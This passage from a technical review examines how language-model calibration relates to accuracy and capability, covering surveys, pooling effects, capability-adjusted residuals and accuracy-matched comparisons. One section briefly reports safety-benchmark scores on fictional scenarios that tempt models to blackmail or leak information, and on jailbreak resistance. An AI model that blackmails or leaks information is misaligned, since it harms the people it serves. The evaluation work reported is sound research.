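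To find out how reinforcement learning affects calibration, researchers would need to test the same model immediately before and after that stage and have it reason at equal length both times. If its stated confidence became better calibrated only when it reasoned for longer, the improvement would come from the extra reasoning and not from a better ability to judge its answers.

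## Surveys of calibration across many released models

Surveys compare models that have already been released to see whether the more accurate ones are better calibrated. They cover many more models and training recipes than controlled experiments do, but they don't hold any variables fixed. In three such surveys, calibration error had little or no relationship with accuracy, even though calibration error often falls as models get larger within a family.

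### Calibration error and the Brier score

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and 26 chat models from eight developers, with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. They measured each model's RMS calibration error and Brier score on MMLU, PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between accuracy and calibration, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100% if the orders match exactly and 0% if they are unrelated. They reversed the calibration scores, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models are better calibrated.

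On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and RMS calibration error was 2.5% for base models and 20.1% for chat models. The correlation between accuracy and the Brier score was much higher, at 98.6% for base models and 95.5% for chat models. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, with correlations of 15.2% for the RMS error and 98.5% for the Brier score.

The Brier score follows accuracy so closely because of its refinement term. Ranking released models by Brier score gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so a developer could present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS error for comparing models. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

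### Other tests and temperature tuning

Ren and colleagues write that their results did not change significantly between datasets or with temperature tuning. That is true of the Brier score, but the correlations for RMS error vary a lot:

| Test | Base | Chat | Base, tuned | Chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.5% | 20.1% | −35.9% | −8.2% |
| PIQA | 31.9% | 47.9% | −11.1% | −7.0% |
| MedQA | 41.2% | 38.6% | 12.4% | 31.0% |

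Without tuning, all six correlations are positive, and the lowest in both groups is for MMLU, the test in the paper's main results. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, and two of the six are above that level. More accurate models therefore seem somewhat better calibrated on these tests, though the relationship is far weaker than for the Brier score.

Temperature tuning lowered all six correlations and made four of them negative. Part of the accurate models' calibration advantage therefore came from their overall level of confidence, which a single fitted number can correct. The negative values may come from the weakest models, because a high temperature can calibrate them by spreading their probability evenly over the options.

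Chance could also account for much of the variation. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 20.1% for 26 models would run from about −20% to 55%, and the interval around 2.5% for the 27 base models would run from about −36% to 40%. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family resemble each other. The survey rules out a relationship as strong as the Brier score's, but not a moderate one.

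### Accuracy and general capability

For most safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues report the correlation with a general capability score, which is the first principal component of 12 benchmarks. For calibration, they instead report the correlation with accuracy on the same test used to measure calibration. Their finding that calibration correlates weakly with capability therefore depends on how well accuracy on one test represents general capability.

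The other correlations in the paper limit how different the answer could be. Let $r_{CM}$ be the correlation between capability score and MMLU accuracy, and $r_{ME}$ the correlation between MMLU accuracy and calibration. If both come from the same models and test results, the correlation between capability and calibration must lie between

$$r_{CM}\,r_{ME} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{CM}^2)(1-r_{ME}^2)}.$$

For base models, $r_{CM}$ is 93.1%, so the correlation between capability and RMS error is between −34% and 39%, which is low by the paper's standard. For chat models, $r_{CM}$ is only 83.2%, and the range is −38% to 71%. General capability and calibration could therefore be fairly strongly related among the chat models, even though MMLU accuracy correlates only weakly with calibration.

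### How much worse are chat models?

Ren and colleagues also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Every base model except Yi 9B has a close chat counterpart, so the two groups are well matched. This supports the claim that post-training harms calibration across many developers' training recipes.

The size of the effect is unclear because the paper does not specify whether 11.5% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the base models had an average error of 0.10, a relative increase would raise it to about 0.11, while a percentage-point increase would raise it to 0.215. The paper has no table of individual models' errors that would show which is meant.

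An average can also hide differences between training recipes. Some developers may have made calibration much worse while others improved it, as happened in the smaller before-and-after experiments.

### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They asked each model every question in two wordings, without examples, and took the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter as its confidence.

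Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21 (p = 0.47), so more accurate models tended to have slightly lower calibration error, but this could easily be due to chance. Plaut and colleagues conclude that calibration does not improve with capability.

After accounting for the reversed sign, this is almost the same result Ren and colleagues found for chat models on MMLU. But the two surveys are not independent, because 11 of the 14 models also appear in the larger survey. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve fairly strongly with accuracy.

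One scoring rule may also have made weak models look better calibrated than they were. If a response contained no recognizable answer, Plaut and colleagues marked it as wrong and set its confidence to zero. That counts as perfect calibration, although the model expressed no doubt. Such responses came mostly from weaker models such as Falcon 7B, but they were rare, so the effect is probably small.

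Average confidence must have risen a great deal across the survey even though ECE showed no trend, because accuracy ranged from 29% in Falcon 7B to 87% in GPT-4 Turbo. If two models have equal ECE and are both overconfident at every confidence level, the more accurate model's average confidence must be higher by exactly the difference in accuracy. By comparison, the verbalized confidence in Shen's experiments was nearly constant.

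An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so a model that gets 98% of these questions right cannot have an ECE above 0.02. If future overconfident models approach perfect accuracy on the same tests, their ECE must fall, whether or not they become better at judging their answers. This limits how far the lack of correlation can extend to future models, although Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may hold for them.

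### Better ranking without better calibration

Discrimination did improve with accuracy in the same survey. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the ten most accurate models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording, compared with only 20 of 40 among the other four models.

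Comparing the smallest and largest models in each family shows where the trend comes from:

| Models | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B → 40B | 29.1% → 44.2% | 0.518 → 0.596 |
| Llama 2 7B → 70B | 40.6% → 58.3% | 0.573 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | 58.6% → 78.4% | 0.712 → 0.817 |
| Yi 6B → 34B | 52.1% → 69.0% | 0.668 → 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B → Mixtral 8x7B | 56.9% → 69.0% | 0.635 → 0.616 |

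AUROC rose clearly in the Falcon and Llama families, barely changed in Yi, and fell slightly from Mistral to Mixtral. Accuracy rose by at least 12 points in all five families, so higher accuracy does not guarantee better discrimination.

Models with similar accuracy also differed widely in AUROC. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. The overall trend is strong, but it would be a poor predictor of any single model's AUROC.

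A model with good discrimination can be useful even if it is overconfident. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

This threshold is 50% for $c = 1$ and 67% for $c = 2$. An overconfident model's confidence would exceed it on many questions the model should decline. Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold using 20 questions with known answers, and the models' scores improved substantially for both values of $c$. A user who can collect a few labelled examples may therefore care more about AUROC than ECE.

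### Semantic confidence across 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Each evaluation tested one model on one of four datasets with one style of response. Because developers often do not publish how much data or computation they used, the researchers took semantic accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Semantic accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is right.

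Base models that answered in a word or a sentence showed no correlation between semantic accuracy and calibration error. Even models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This is better evidence for the theory than a low correlation alone, which would also occur if all the models were equally badly calibrated.

Because nearly every model has a low calibration error, the differences between models are small, and sampling noise or details of the prompt could hide a slight trend with accuracy.

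Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this uniformity to developers' shared practice of stopping language model training before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to reduce the number of errors.

In multiple-choice experiments by Kadavath et al. and Zhu et al., by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated. This may be because a small model's bias towards a particular answer letter raises its error on multiple-choice tests but has no effect when it answers in its own words.

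### Overconfident and underconfident models

The post-trained models, and base models that used chain of thought, were often miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues classified each combination of dataset, model type and response style in these results as mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident. Among the overconfident combinations, accuracy had little relationship with calibration error, except that the error could not exceed one minus accuracy.

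Underconfident combinations have no such ceiling, and they also showed little correlation between error and accuracy over most of the range. Error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, but the researchers are unsure whether this pattern is robust. The pattern is not mathematically required, because a model whose most common answer is always right can still be underconfident.

Separating underconfidence from overconfidence matters because ECE ignores the sign of the error. With chain of thought, post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. If a model has 75% confidence on two tests and is right 95% of the time on one and 55% on the other, its ECE is 0.20 on both. Raising its confidence would improve its calibration on the first test but worsen it on the second.

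The researchers made this division after seeing the results, so it describes the models they tested but does not predict which way a new one will err. A model's accuracy on each test may be a better guide, since the direction of the error changed with how hard the problems were.

### Reasoning models on very hard questions

Most of the models in these surveys answer without long reasoning, and many are old. In April 2025, the AI benchmarking company Scale reported that OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had significantly lower calibration error than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (Scale, 2025). Calibration error here was the gap between the models' verbalized (stated) confidence and their accuracy.

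Such a hard test is useful because low accuracy leaves plenty of room for overconfidence. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 10% to 20%, its calibration error falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. If the error instead fell by 0.30 with the same gain in accuracy, most of the improvement would have to come from lower or better-placed confidence.

The result fits the evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than comparable models. But o3 and o4-mini differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparison does not show which change lowered the error. It also does not show whether the frontier models of 2026 are well calibrated.

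### How pooling can hide a trend

Calibration can improve with accuracy in every family and still show no trend across all the models together. The following invented example has three families with three sizes each:

| Family | Small: accuracy, ECE | Medium: accuracy, ECE | Large: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 0.14 | 50%, 0.11 | 60%, 0.08 |
| B | 50%, 0.17 | 60%, 0.14 | 70%, 0.11 |
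| C | 60%, 0.20 | 70%, 0.17 | 80%, 0.14 |

Within each family, ECE falls by 0.03 with each step up in size. Across all nine models, however, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is exactly zero, because the difference between families cancels the trend within them. Family C is more accurate than family A at each size but also worse calibrated, perhaps because its developer used more intensive preference fine-tuning.

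The slope of a line fitted to all the models is a weighted average:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\,b_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $b_{\text{within}}$ is the slope within families, $b_{\text{between}}$ is the slope through the family averages, and $w$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that lies within families. In the example, the two slopes are −0.3 and +0.3, and $w$ is one half, so the pooled slope is zero.

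The choice of models in a survey determines how much the overall trend reflects differences between families and how much it reflects improvement within them. If the researchers left out the small and large models, only the differences between families would remain, and more accurate models would look worse calibrated. If they included more sizes from each family, the improvement within families would start to dominate. Neither change would provide new evidence about how size affects calibration.

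Pooling models from different families could explain the weak trend among chat models in the first two surveys. Ren and colleagues report only correlations across all the models in each group, so their results are compatible with a clear improvement within families. Qwen1.5 supplies 8 of their 26 chat models, so the way those models were trained has a large influence on the result.

Pooling is a less likely explanation for the base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' survey. It could hide a large improvement within families only if some small models were badly calibrated, and hardly any were.

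### Why a survey cannot separate size from recipe

Grouping the models by family would remove some of the differences between developers, but it would not isolate the effect of size. Developers can give their larger models different training data or a different amount of post-training, and they do not always publish these choices. Suppose every tenfold increase in parameters lowers ECE by 0.03 but comes with heavier post-training that raises it by 0.03. A survey would then find no trend, just as it would if neither size nor post-training had any effect.

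Adding more models would not separate the effects of size and post-training if the two continued to rise together. The survey would need models of equal size with different post-training, or of different sizes with the same post-training.

Using accuracy instead of size creates another problem, because accuracy also depends on the training recipe. In the survey by Plaut and colleagues, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B had almost the same accuracy, 58.3% and 58.6%, although the first has nearly nine times as many parameters. Their AUROCs were also close, at 0.694 and 0.712. In this pair, accuracy predicts discrimination much better than size does, but the comparison can't show which part of Llama 3's recipe made up for its smaller size.

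Post-training can change which of two models scores as more capable. In Ren and colleagues' rankings, the base version of Qwen1.5 72B has a higher capability score than the base version of Qwen1.5 32B (2.14 versus 1.91), but the 72B chat model scores lower than the 32B chat model (0.76 versus 0.93). If the same post-training also changed calibration, a correlation between capability and calibration would partly reflect this common cause.

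Training computation would be a more direct measure of scale than accuracy. Ren and colleagues report its correlation with many safety benchmarks, but not with calibration. A correlation with calibration would still not separate the number of parameters from the amount of training text, because they estimate computation for most models as six times the product of the two.

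## Statistical adjustment: calibration compared with what capability predicts

A survey can show whether a model is better calibrated than other models of the same capability, even though it can't hold developers' training recipes fixed. Researchers could fit a line that predicts calibration error from capability, then measure how far each model's error is above or below it. This method comes from work on image classifiers, where more accurate models also tend to do better on unfamiliar images, even when nobody has tried to make them robust.

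### Effective robustness in image classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem. One classifier is right on 80% of the usual test images and 75% of a shifted set, which contains images of the same classes gathered in a different way. Another is right on 90% of the usual images and 76% of the shifted set. The second classifier is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

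To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues collected 204 classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on the usual images without any technique for robustness. The researchers converted each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, and fitted a straight line through the standard models to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. If $\beta$ is the prediction, converted back to an accuracy, the *effective robustness* of a classifier $f$ is

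$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr).$$

A standard model should score about zero, however accurate it is. On ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers made by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line explained nearly all the variation between standard models ($r^2$ = 1.00).

Most robustness techniques did not raise a model above the line on natural shifts like this one. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. One model trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 points above the line, but another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. Differences this small are meaningful only because the standard models lie so close to the line.

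A model can also rise above the line while becoming less accurate. Some classifiers trained to resist images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But among those with the ResNet-50 architecture, accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 points lower on average than without this training. They were above the line because their standard accuracy had fallen too, which lowered the prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a model. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

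### The calibration residual

The same subtraction works for calibration. Let $s(f)$ be a model's capability score and $g$ a curve fitted to the calibration errors of ordinary models. The calibration residual is

$$R(f) = \mathrm{ECE}(f) - g\bigl(s(f)\bigr).$$

A negative residual is good, because it means the model's calibration error is lower than its capability predicts. The models have to answer the same questions in the same format, and the researchers have to measure their confidence the same way, or the residual will also reflect differences in how the models were tested.

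A literature search found no paper that computes this residual for language models. The measure described here therefore combines Taori and colleagues' baseline, ordinary calibration scores and the capability scores used in surveys. The closest work found on language models, by Yang and colleagues, also controls for accuracy, but by matching or reweighting answers rather than fitting a baseline across models.

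### A hypothetical example

Suppose that ordinary chat models follow the line

$$\text{predicted ECE} = 0.40 - 0.35 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

All the models in this table are hypothetical:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Predicted ECE | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Larger model from the same developer | 80% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Another developer's model, with no calibration method | 60% | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
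| Ordinary model after temperature scaling | 60% | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

The larger model's ECE is more than a third lower than the ordinary model's, but its residual is also zero. Its developer could not use the lower ECE as evidence of a new calibration method, because any ordinary model with 80% accuracy would have about the same ECE.

A residual shows that a model is unusually well calibrated for its capability, but it doesn't show the cause. The other developer's model and the temperature-scaled model have the same accuracy, ECE and residual, although only the second has had a calibration method applied. The other developer may have used lighter preference fine-tuning or more varied instruction data.

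Comparing the ordinary model before and after temperature scaling does identify the cause, since nothing else about the model changed. This comparison is the calibration counterpart of relative robustness. When a method changes a model from $f$ to $f'$, the residual changes by

$$R(f') - R(f) = \bigl[\mathrm{ECE}(f') - \mathrm{ECE}(f)\bigr] - \bigl[g(s(f')) - g(s(f))\bigr].$$

Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, so the second bracket is zero. The residual therefore changes by exactly as much as ECE, and the baseline is unnecessary.

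The baseline matters when a method also changes accuracy, but in that case it can make a harmful method look good. Suppose a method lowers the larger model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and raises its ECE from 0.12 to 0.15. The predicted ECE at 50% accuracy is 0.225, so the residual improves from 0 to −0.075 even though the model is less accurate and worse calibrated. As with robustness, a useful calibration method should improve both the residual and the raw ECE without a large loss of accuracy.

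### When capability predicts little

Adjustment makes a difference only if capability predicts calibration error. If researchers fit a least-squares line and the correlation between capability and the raw score is $r$, the correlation between the raw scores and the residuals is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$:

| Correlation with capability (either sign) | Correlation between raw scores and residuals |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | above 0.999 |
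| 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.986 | 0.17 |

The two smallest correlations are close to those in the *Safetywashing* survey for RMS calibration error on MMLU, and the largest is close to those for the Brier score on MMLU. The survey's correlations are rank correlations, so the formula applies to lines fitted to ranks. Adjusting the RMS errors would leave the order of the models almost unchanged. Adjusting the Brier scores would change the order greatly, but less than 3% of the original variation would remain, and much of that could be noise.

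The correlation of 0.67 comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared pairs of models on five sets of questions. Each pair was either a small and a large model from one family or the same model with and without a reasoning mode. The larger one model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's. Comparing such closely related models probably explains why the relationship is so much stronger than in surveys that pool many developers' models, where differences between families can hide it.

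A weak overall correlation therefore doesn't make raw scores safe to compare. In the invented example, ECE falls by 0.03 with each step up in size within each of the three families but shows no overall trend, so the fitted line is flat and predicts an ECE of 0.14 for every model. The smallest model in family A has a residual of 0 and the largest has −0.06. The family's developer could improve the residual just by building a larger model, which is the effect the adjustment was supposed to remove. If each family had its own intercept, the fitted slope would be the slope within families and all nine residuals would be zero.

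### The ceiling and the shape of the baseline

A straight line must fail at high accuracy because an overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed one minus its accuracy. The hypothetical line crosses this ceiling at about 92% accuracy. At 95%, it predicts an ECE of 0.0675, but the ceiling is 0.05. Even a model with 100% confidence in every answer would therefore have a residual of −0.0175 and appear slightly better calibrated than expected.

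Taori and colleagues fitted two lines as their baseline for ImageNet-A, one for models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 and one for models with higher. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models in the lower group scored close to chance on it, whatever their exact standard accuracy, while scores in the higher group rose steeply with standard accuracy. A single line would have predicted the wrong accuracy for models in both groups.

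The simplest repair for calibration is to use the lower of the line and the ceiling as the prediction. This removes the false credit at 95% accuracy, but a model that is 100% confident in every answer then gets a residual of zero, as if its confidence were typical. A harder test would avoid this problem. The repair also doesn't suit underconfident models, whose ECE can exceed the ceiling. Researchers could give them a separate baseline, or replace ECE with average confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error.

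ECE cannot fall below zero, so the best possible residual is −0.19 at 60% accuracy but only −0.12 at 80%. If two perfectly calibrated models had these accuracies, the weaker one would look better calibrated.

A model could also reach the best possible residual by always reporting its own average accuracy, which is uninformative. Adjusting a score for capability doesn't remove flaws like this. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

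### Ratios and differences

Dividing ECE by its ceiling, $1-a$, gives the share of the possible overconfidence that a model shows, without requiring a fitted line. But this ratio can lead to a different conclusion from the residual. The ordinary model in the example, with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.19, reaches 47.5% of its ceiling. The larger model, with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.12, reaches 60%. The larger model is better calibrated by raw ECE, equally well calibrated by the residual and worse calibrated by the ratio.

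In a study of image classifiers, the choice between a ratio and a residual reversed the sign of a result. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained vision transformers to copy a teacher model's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on the others. Across 15 training runs, the ratio of accuracy on shifted images to standard accuracy, used as the measure of robustness, rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.978. When Ponnock instead calculated residuals from a fitted baseline, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models were used to fit the baseline.

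Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Suppose that longer training raises standard accuracy from 80% to 90% and shifted accuracy from 36% to 43%. The ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.48. But if other models typically gain 10 points of shifted accuracy over the same range, this model has gained 3 points less than expected, so its residual has fallen. Ponnock found this pattern, with shifted accuracy improving more slowly than the trend across models predicted.

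Ponnock made the check after the main analysis, and the 24 models available for the baseline ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3% in standard accuracy. The exact correlations are therefore uncertain, though their sign was the same for all three baselines. Ponnock's main conclusions rest on comparisons between models of nearly equal standard accuracy, for which both forms give the same order.

Researchers who adapt measures of human self-knowledge to language models face the same choice. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), they measure $d'$, how well a model tells the right option from the wrong one in a task, and meta-$d'$, how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on the same scale. They then report either the ratio, meta-$d'$/$d'$, or the difference, meta-$d'$ − $d'$. A model with a meta-$d'$ of 1.5 and a $d'$ of 2.0 has a ratio of 0.75 and a difference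 of −0.5. A second model with a meta-$d'$ of 0.6 and a $d'$ of 1.0 has a ratio of 0.60 and a difference of −0.4, so it is worse than the first by the ratio but better by the difference.

These measures adjust discrimination, not calibration, for ability. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the approach but notes that recent studies have challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of task ability.

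### Which models belong in the baseline

Taori and colleagues could fit their baseline to standard models because they knew how each classifier had been trained. Developers of language models often don't publish enough detail about training to allow this. If some developers already use a calibration method, their models will lower the baseline. Suppose half the models with 60% accuracy have an ECE of 0.19 and the other half have used a method that lowers it to 0.09. A line fitted to all of them predicts 0.14. The method lowers ECE by 0.10, but the residuals are only −0.05 for the models that used it and +0.05 for those that did not.

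Base and chat models also need separate baselines. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly, so the baseline for those models would be low and nearly flat. A base model with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.06 might be typical of base models, yet its residual against the hypothetical chat baseline would be −0.13.

With separate baselines, however, the average residual is zero in both groups, so comparing residuals can't show whether post-training harms calibration. To find that out, a researcher should compare each chat model with its own base model. A chat baseline is for narrower questions, such as whether a new chat model is better calibrated than other chat models of its capability.

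Separate intercepts for each developer involve the same trade-off. They remove differences in training recipe that would otherwise distort the slope, but if a developer applies a good calibration method to all its models, the developer's intercept absorbs the whole benefit.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether image classifiers with higher calibration error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also do worse on shifted images. The analysis removes the part of each measure that a straight-line fit to the classifier's loss and error rate can explain, with a separate intercept for each group of architectures. The remaining calibration error was associated with worse results on both shifted test sets. Part of this association depended on a single architecture, and it weakened further when the analysis also controlled for how spread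 out the classifiers' predictions were. A calibration residual can therefore reflect other differences between models, even after adjustment for loss, error rate and architecture group.

### How much the choice of models can change

With few models, an adjusted result can depend heavily on which ones are included. Wang and colleagues compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In a set of seven models, those that more reliably recognized harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks (rank correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

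Correlations with capability also changed when more models were included. Wang and colleagues combined accuracy on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into one capability score. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to be less safe in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44. With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41.

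In both cases, the 95% interval for the change includes zero, so the added models may not really differ from the original ones. But this uncertainty is a problem for adjustment, because if a correlation could plausibly be −0.44 or −0.16, the slope of the baseline is uncertain, and so is the residual of any model far from average capability.

Capability also didn't explain large differences between developers. Wang and colleagues converted the safety and capability scores to ranks, removed the part of the safety rank that capability could predict, and compared the remainder across developers. Differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and more than half in the jailbreak test. Among the more capable models, safety scores in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. These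 numbers describe the models tested and don't show that the developers' methods caused the differences.

Calibration may be similar, since post-training recipes also differ between developers. If so, ordinary models will be widely scattered around the baseline, and some will have impressive residuals by chance. Suppose the residuals of ordinary models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 2.3% of them would be at or below −0.10, the value in the hypothetical example. A survey of 26 independent models would have about a 45% chance of including at least one model with a residual that low.

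A developer who reports the best of several models would therefore need a much larger residual to show that that model is unusual. This was less of a problem for Taori and colleagues on ImageNetV2, where standard models fell very close to the line.

### Post-training that changes capability

Post-training can change a model's capability score as well as its calibration, and the adjustment can then hide worse calibration. Suppose post-training lowers an ordinary model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and raises its ECE from 0.19 to 0.22. The lower accuracy raises the predicted ECE from 0.19 to 0.225, so the residual improves slightly, from 0 to −0.005, even though the model is worse calibrated than before.

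Using the original model's capability score for both versions would avoid this, because the prediction would stay at 0.19 and the residual would rise to +0.03. But it would also give a method full credit for any fall in ECE that came only from higher accuracy. Researchers can report the changes in accuracy, ECE and the residual together to show which of these happened.

Safety experiments show that a loss of capability can be mistaken for a different kind of failure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Two of the datasets required answers that were just an option letter or a yes or no. Some models trained on them began to answer harmful requests in the same way. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses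 as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help.

Calibration tests could be similarly misleading if a fine-tuned model no longer follows the expected format. A grader might mark an unreadable answer as wrong while the model's confidence remains high. The formatting failure would then raise ECE even if the model were still as good at judging its knowledge.

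Results can also depend on when training stops. In the same experiments, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved, while accuracy on the training task kept rising for nearly all models and tasks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings based on a specific capability goal, so that safety comparisons don't depend on an arbitrary stopping point. For calibration, this would mean comparing methods after each has reached the same accuracy.

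### Choosing a capability score

A single capability score can underrate models whose training data suit other tasks. For example, a model trained mostly on mathematics and code might correctly answer 80% of the questions in a calibration test but only 60% of those in a general knowledge benchmark. If the knowledge benchmark is the capability score, the hypothetical line predicts an ECE of 0.19 instead of 0.12. The model's residual is 0.07 too low, so the model appears better calibrated for its capability than it is.

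Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own score has this limit, since MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge but not tool use or planning. They considered adding a tool-use benchmark, but in a pilot it rewarded strict syntax. Scores also depend on how a benchmark is run, so Wang and colleagues tested the models themselves under one protocol instead of using developers' published scores, which may come from different prompts or numbers of examples.

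Random error in the capability score also weakens the adjustment, because it flattens the fitted line. If a fifth of the variation in the scores is random error, a true slope of −0.35 becomes −0.28 on average. The line then predicts too high an ECE for the most capable models, which makes their residuals look better than they should, and too low an ECE for the least capable models, which makes theirs look worse.

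If capability is measured by accuracy on the calibration test itself, any error in that accuracy also affects ECE. If an overconfident model happens to get 3 percentage points fewer answers right than it normally would, its ECE rises by about 0.03 but its predicted ECE rises by only about 0.01, so the residual gets worse by about 0.02 through chance alone. Measuring accuracy on one half of the questions and calibration on the other removes this link.

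Splitting the questions doesn't help if the grader makes systematic mistakes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally found that more accurate models used their information less efficiently when assigning confidence. But the automatic grader was biased by answer length. After Cacioli corrected the grading, every model's accuracy rose, by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points, the models' ranking by accuracy changed, and the relationship between accuracy and efficiency disappeared.

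An error of that size would also distort calibration residuals. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 13.3% of an overconfident model's answers as incorrect. The model's ECE rises by 0.133 and its predicted ECE by 0.047, so its residual is 0.086 too high. If the grader does the same to 2.7% of another model's answers, that model's residual is only 0.018 too high. These grading errors alone would create a difference of nearly 0.07 between two models with equally good confidence.

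### Matching answers instead of fitting a line

Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline population by comparing two models at a time. Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), controls for accuracy in three ways:

- *Instance alignment* keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their experiments, this left a median of 78% of the questions.
- *Distribution alignment* keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. To compare a model with 80% accuracy to one with 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.
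- *Candidate alignment* puts both models' answers into one pool and asks each model how likely every answer is to be correct.

Yang and colleagues tested the framework on small and large models, with and without a reasoning mode, using verbalized confidence, P(True) and agreement between repeated samples. The model with the lower raw ECE remained better calibrated under all three kinds of alignment in only 28% of 120 comparisons. In 79% of cases, instance and distribution alignment gave the same result on whether the raw ranking held. They conclude that much of the apparent advantage of larger models and of reasoning comes from higher accuracy.

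Reweighting gives the right result when both models have the same constant confidence. If both always report 90% confidence, the model with 80% accuracy has a raw ECE of 0.10 and the one with 60% accuracy has a raw ECE of 0.30. After reweighting, both have an ECE of 0.30, as they should because their confidence is identical.

But reweighting can penalise a model for confidence that its accuracy justifies. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment lowers the stronger model's weighted accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 80%, so its ECE becomes 0.20 while the weaker model's stays at zero.

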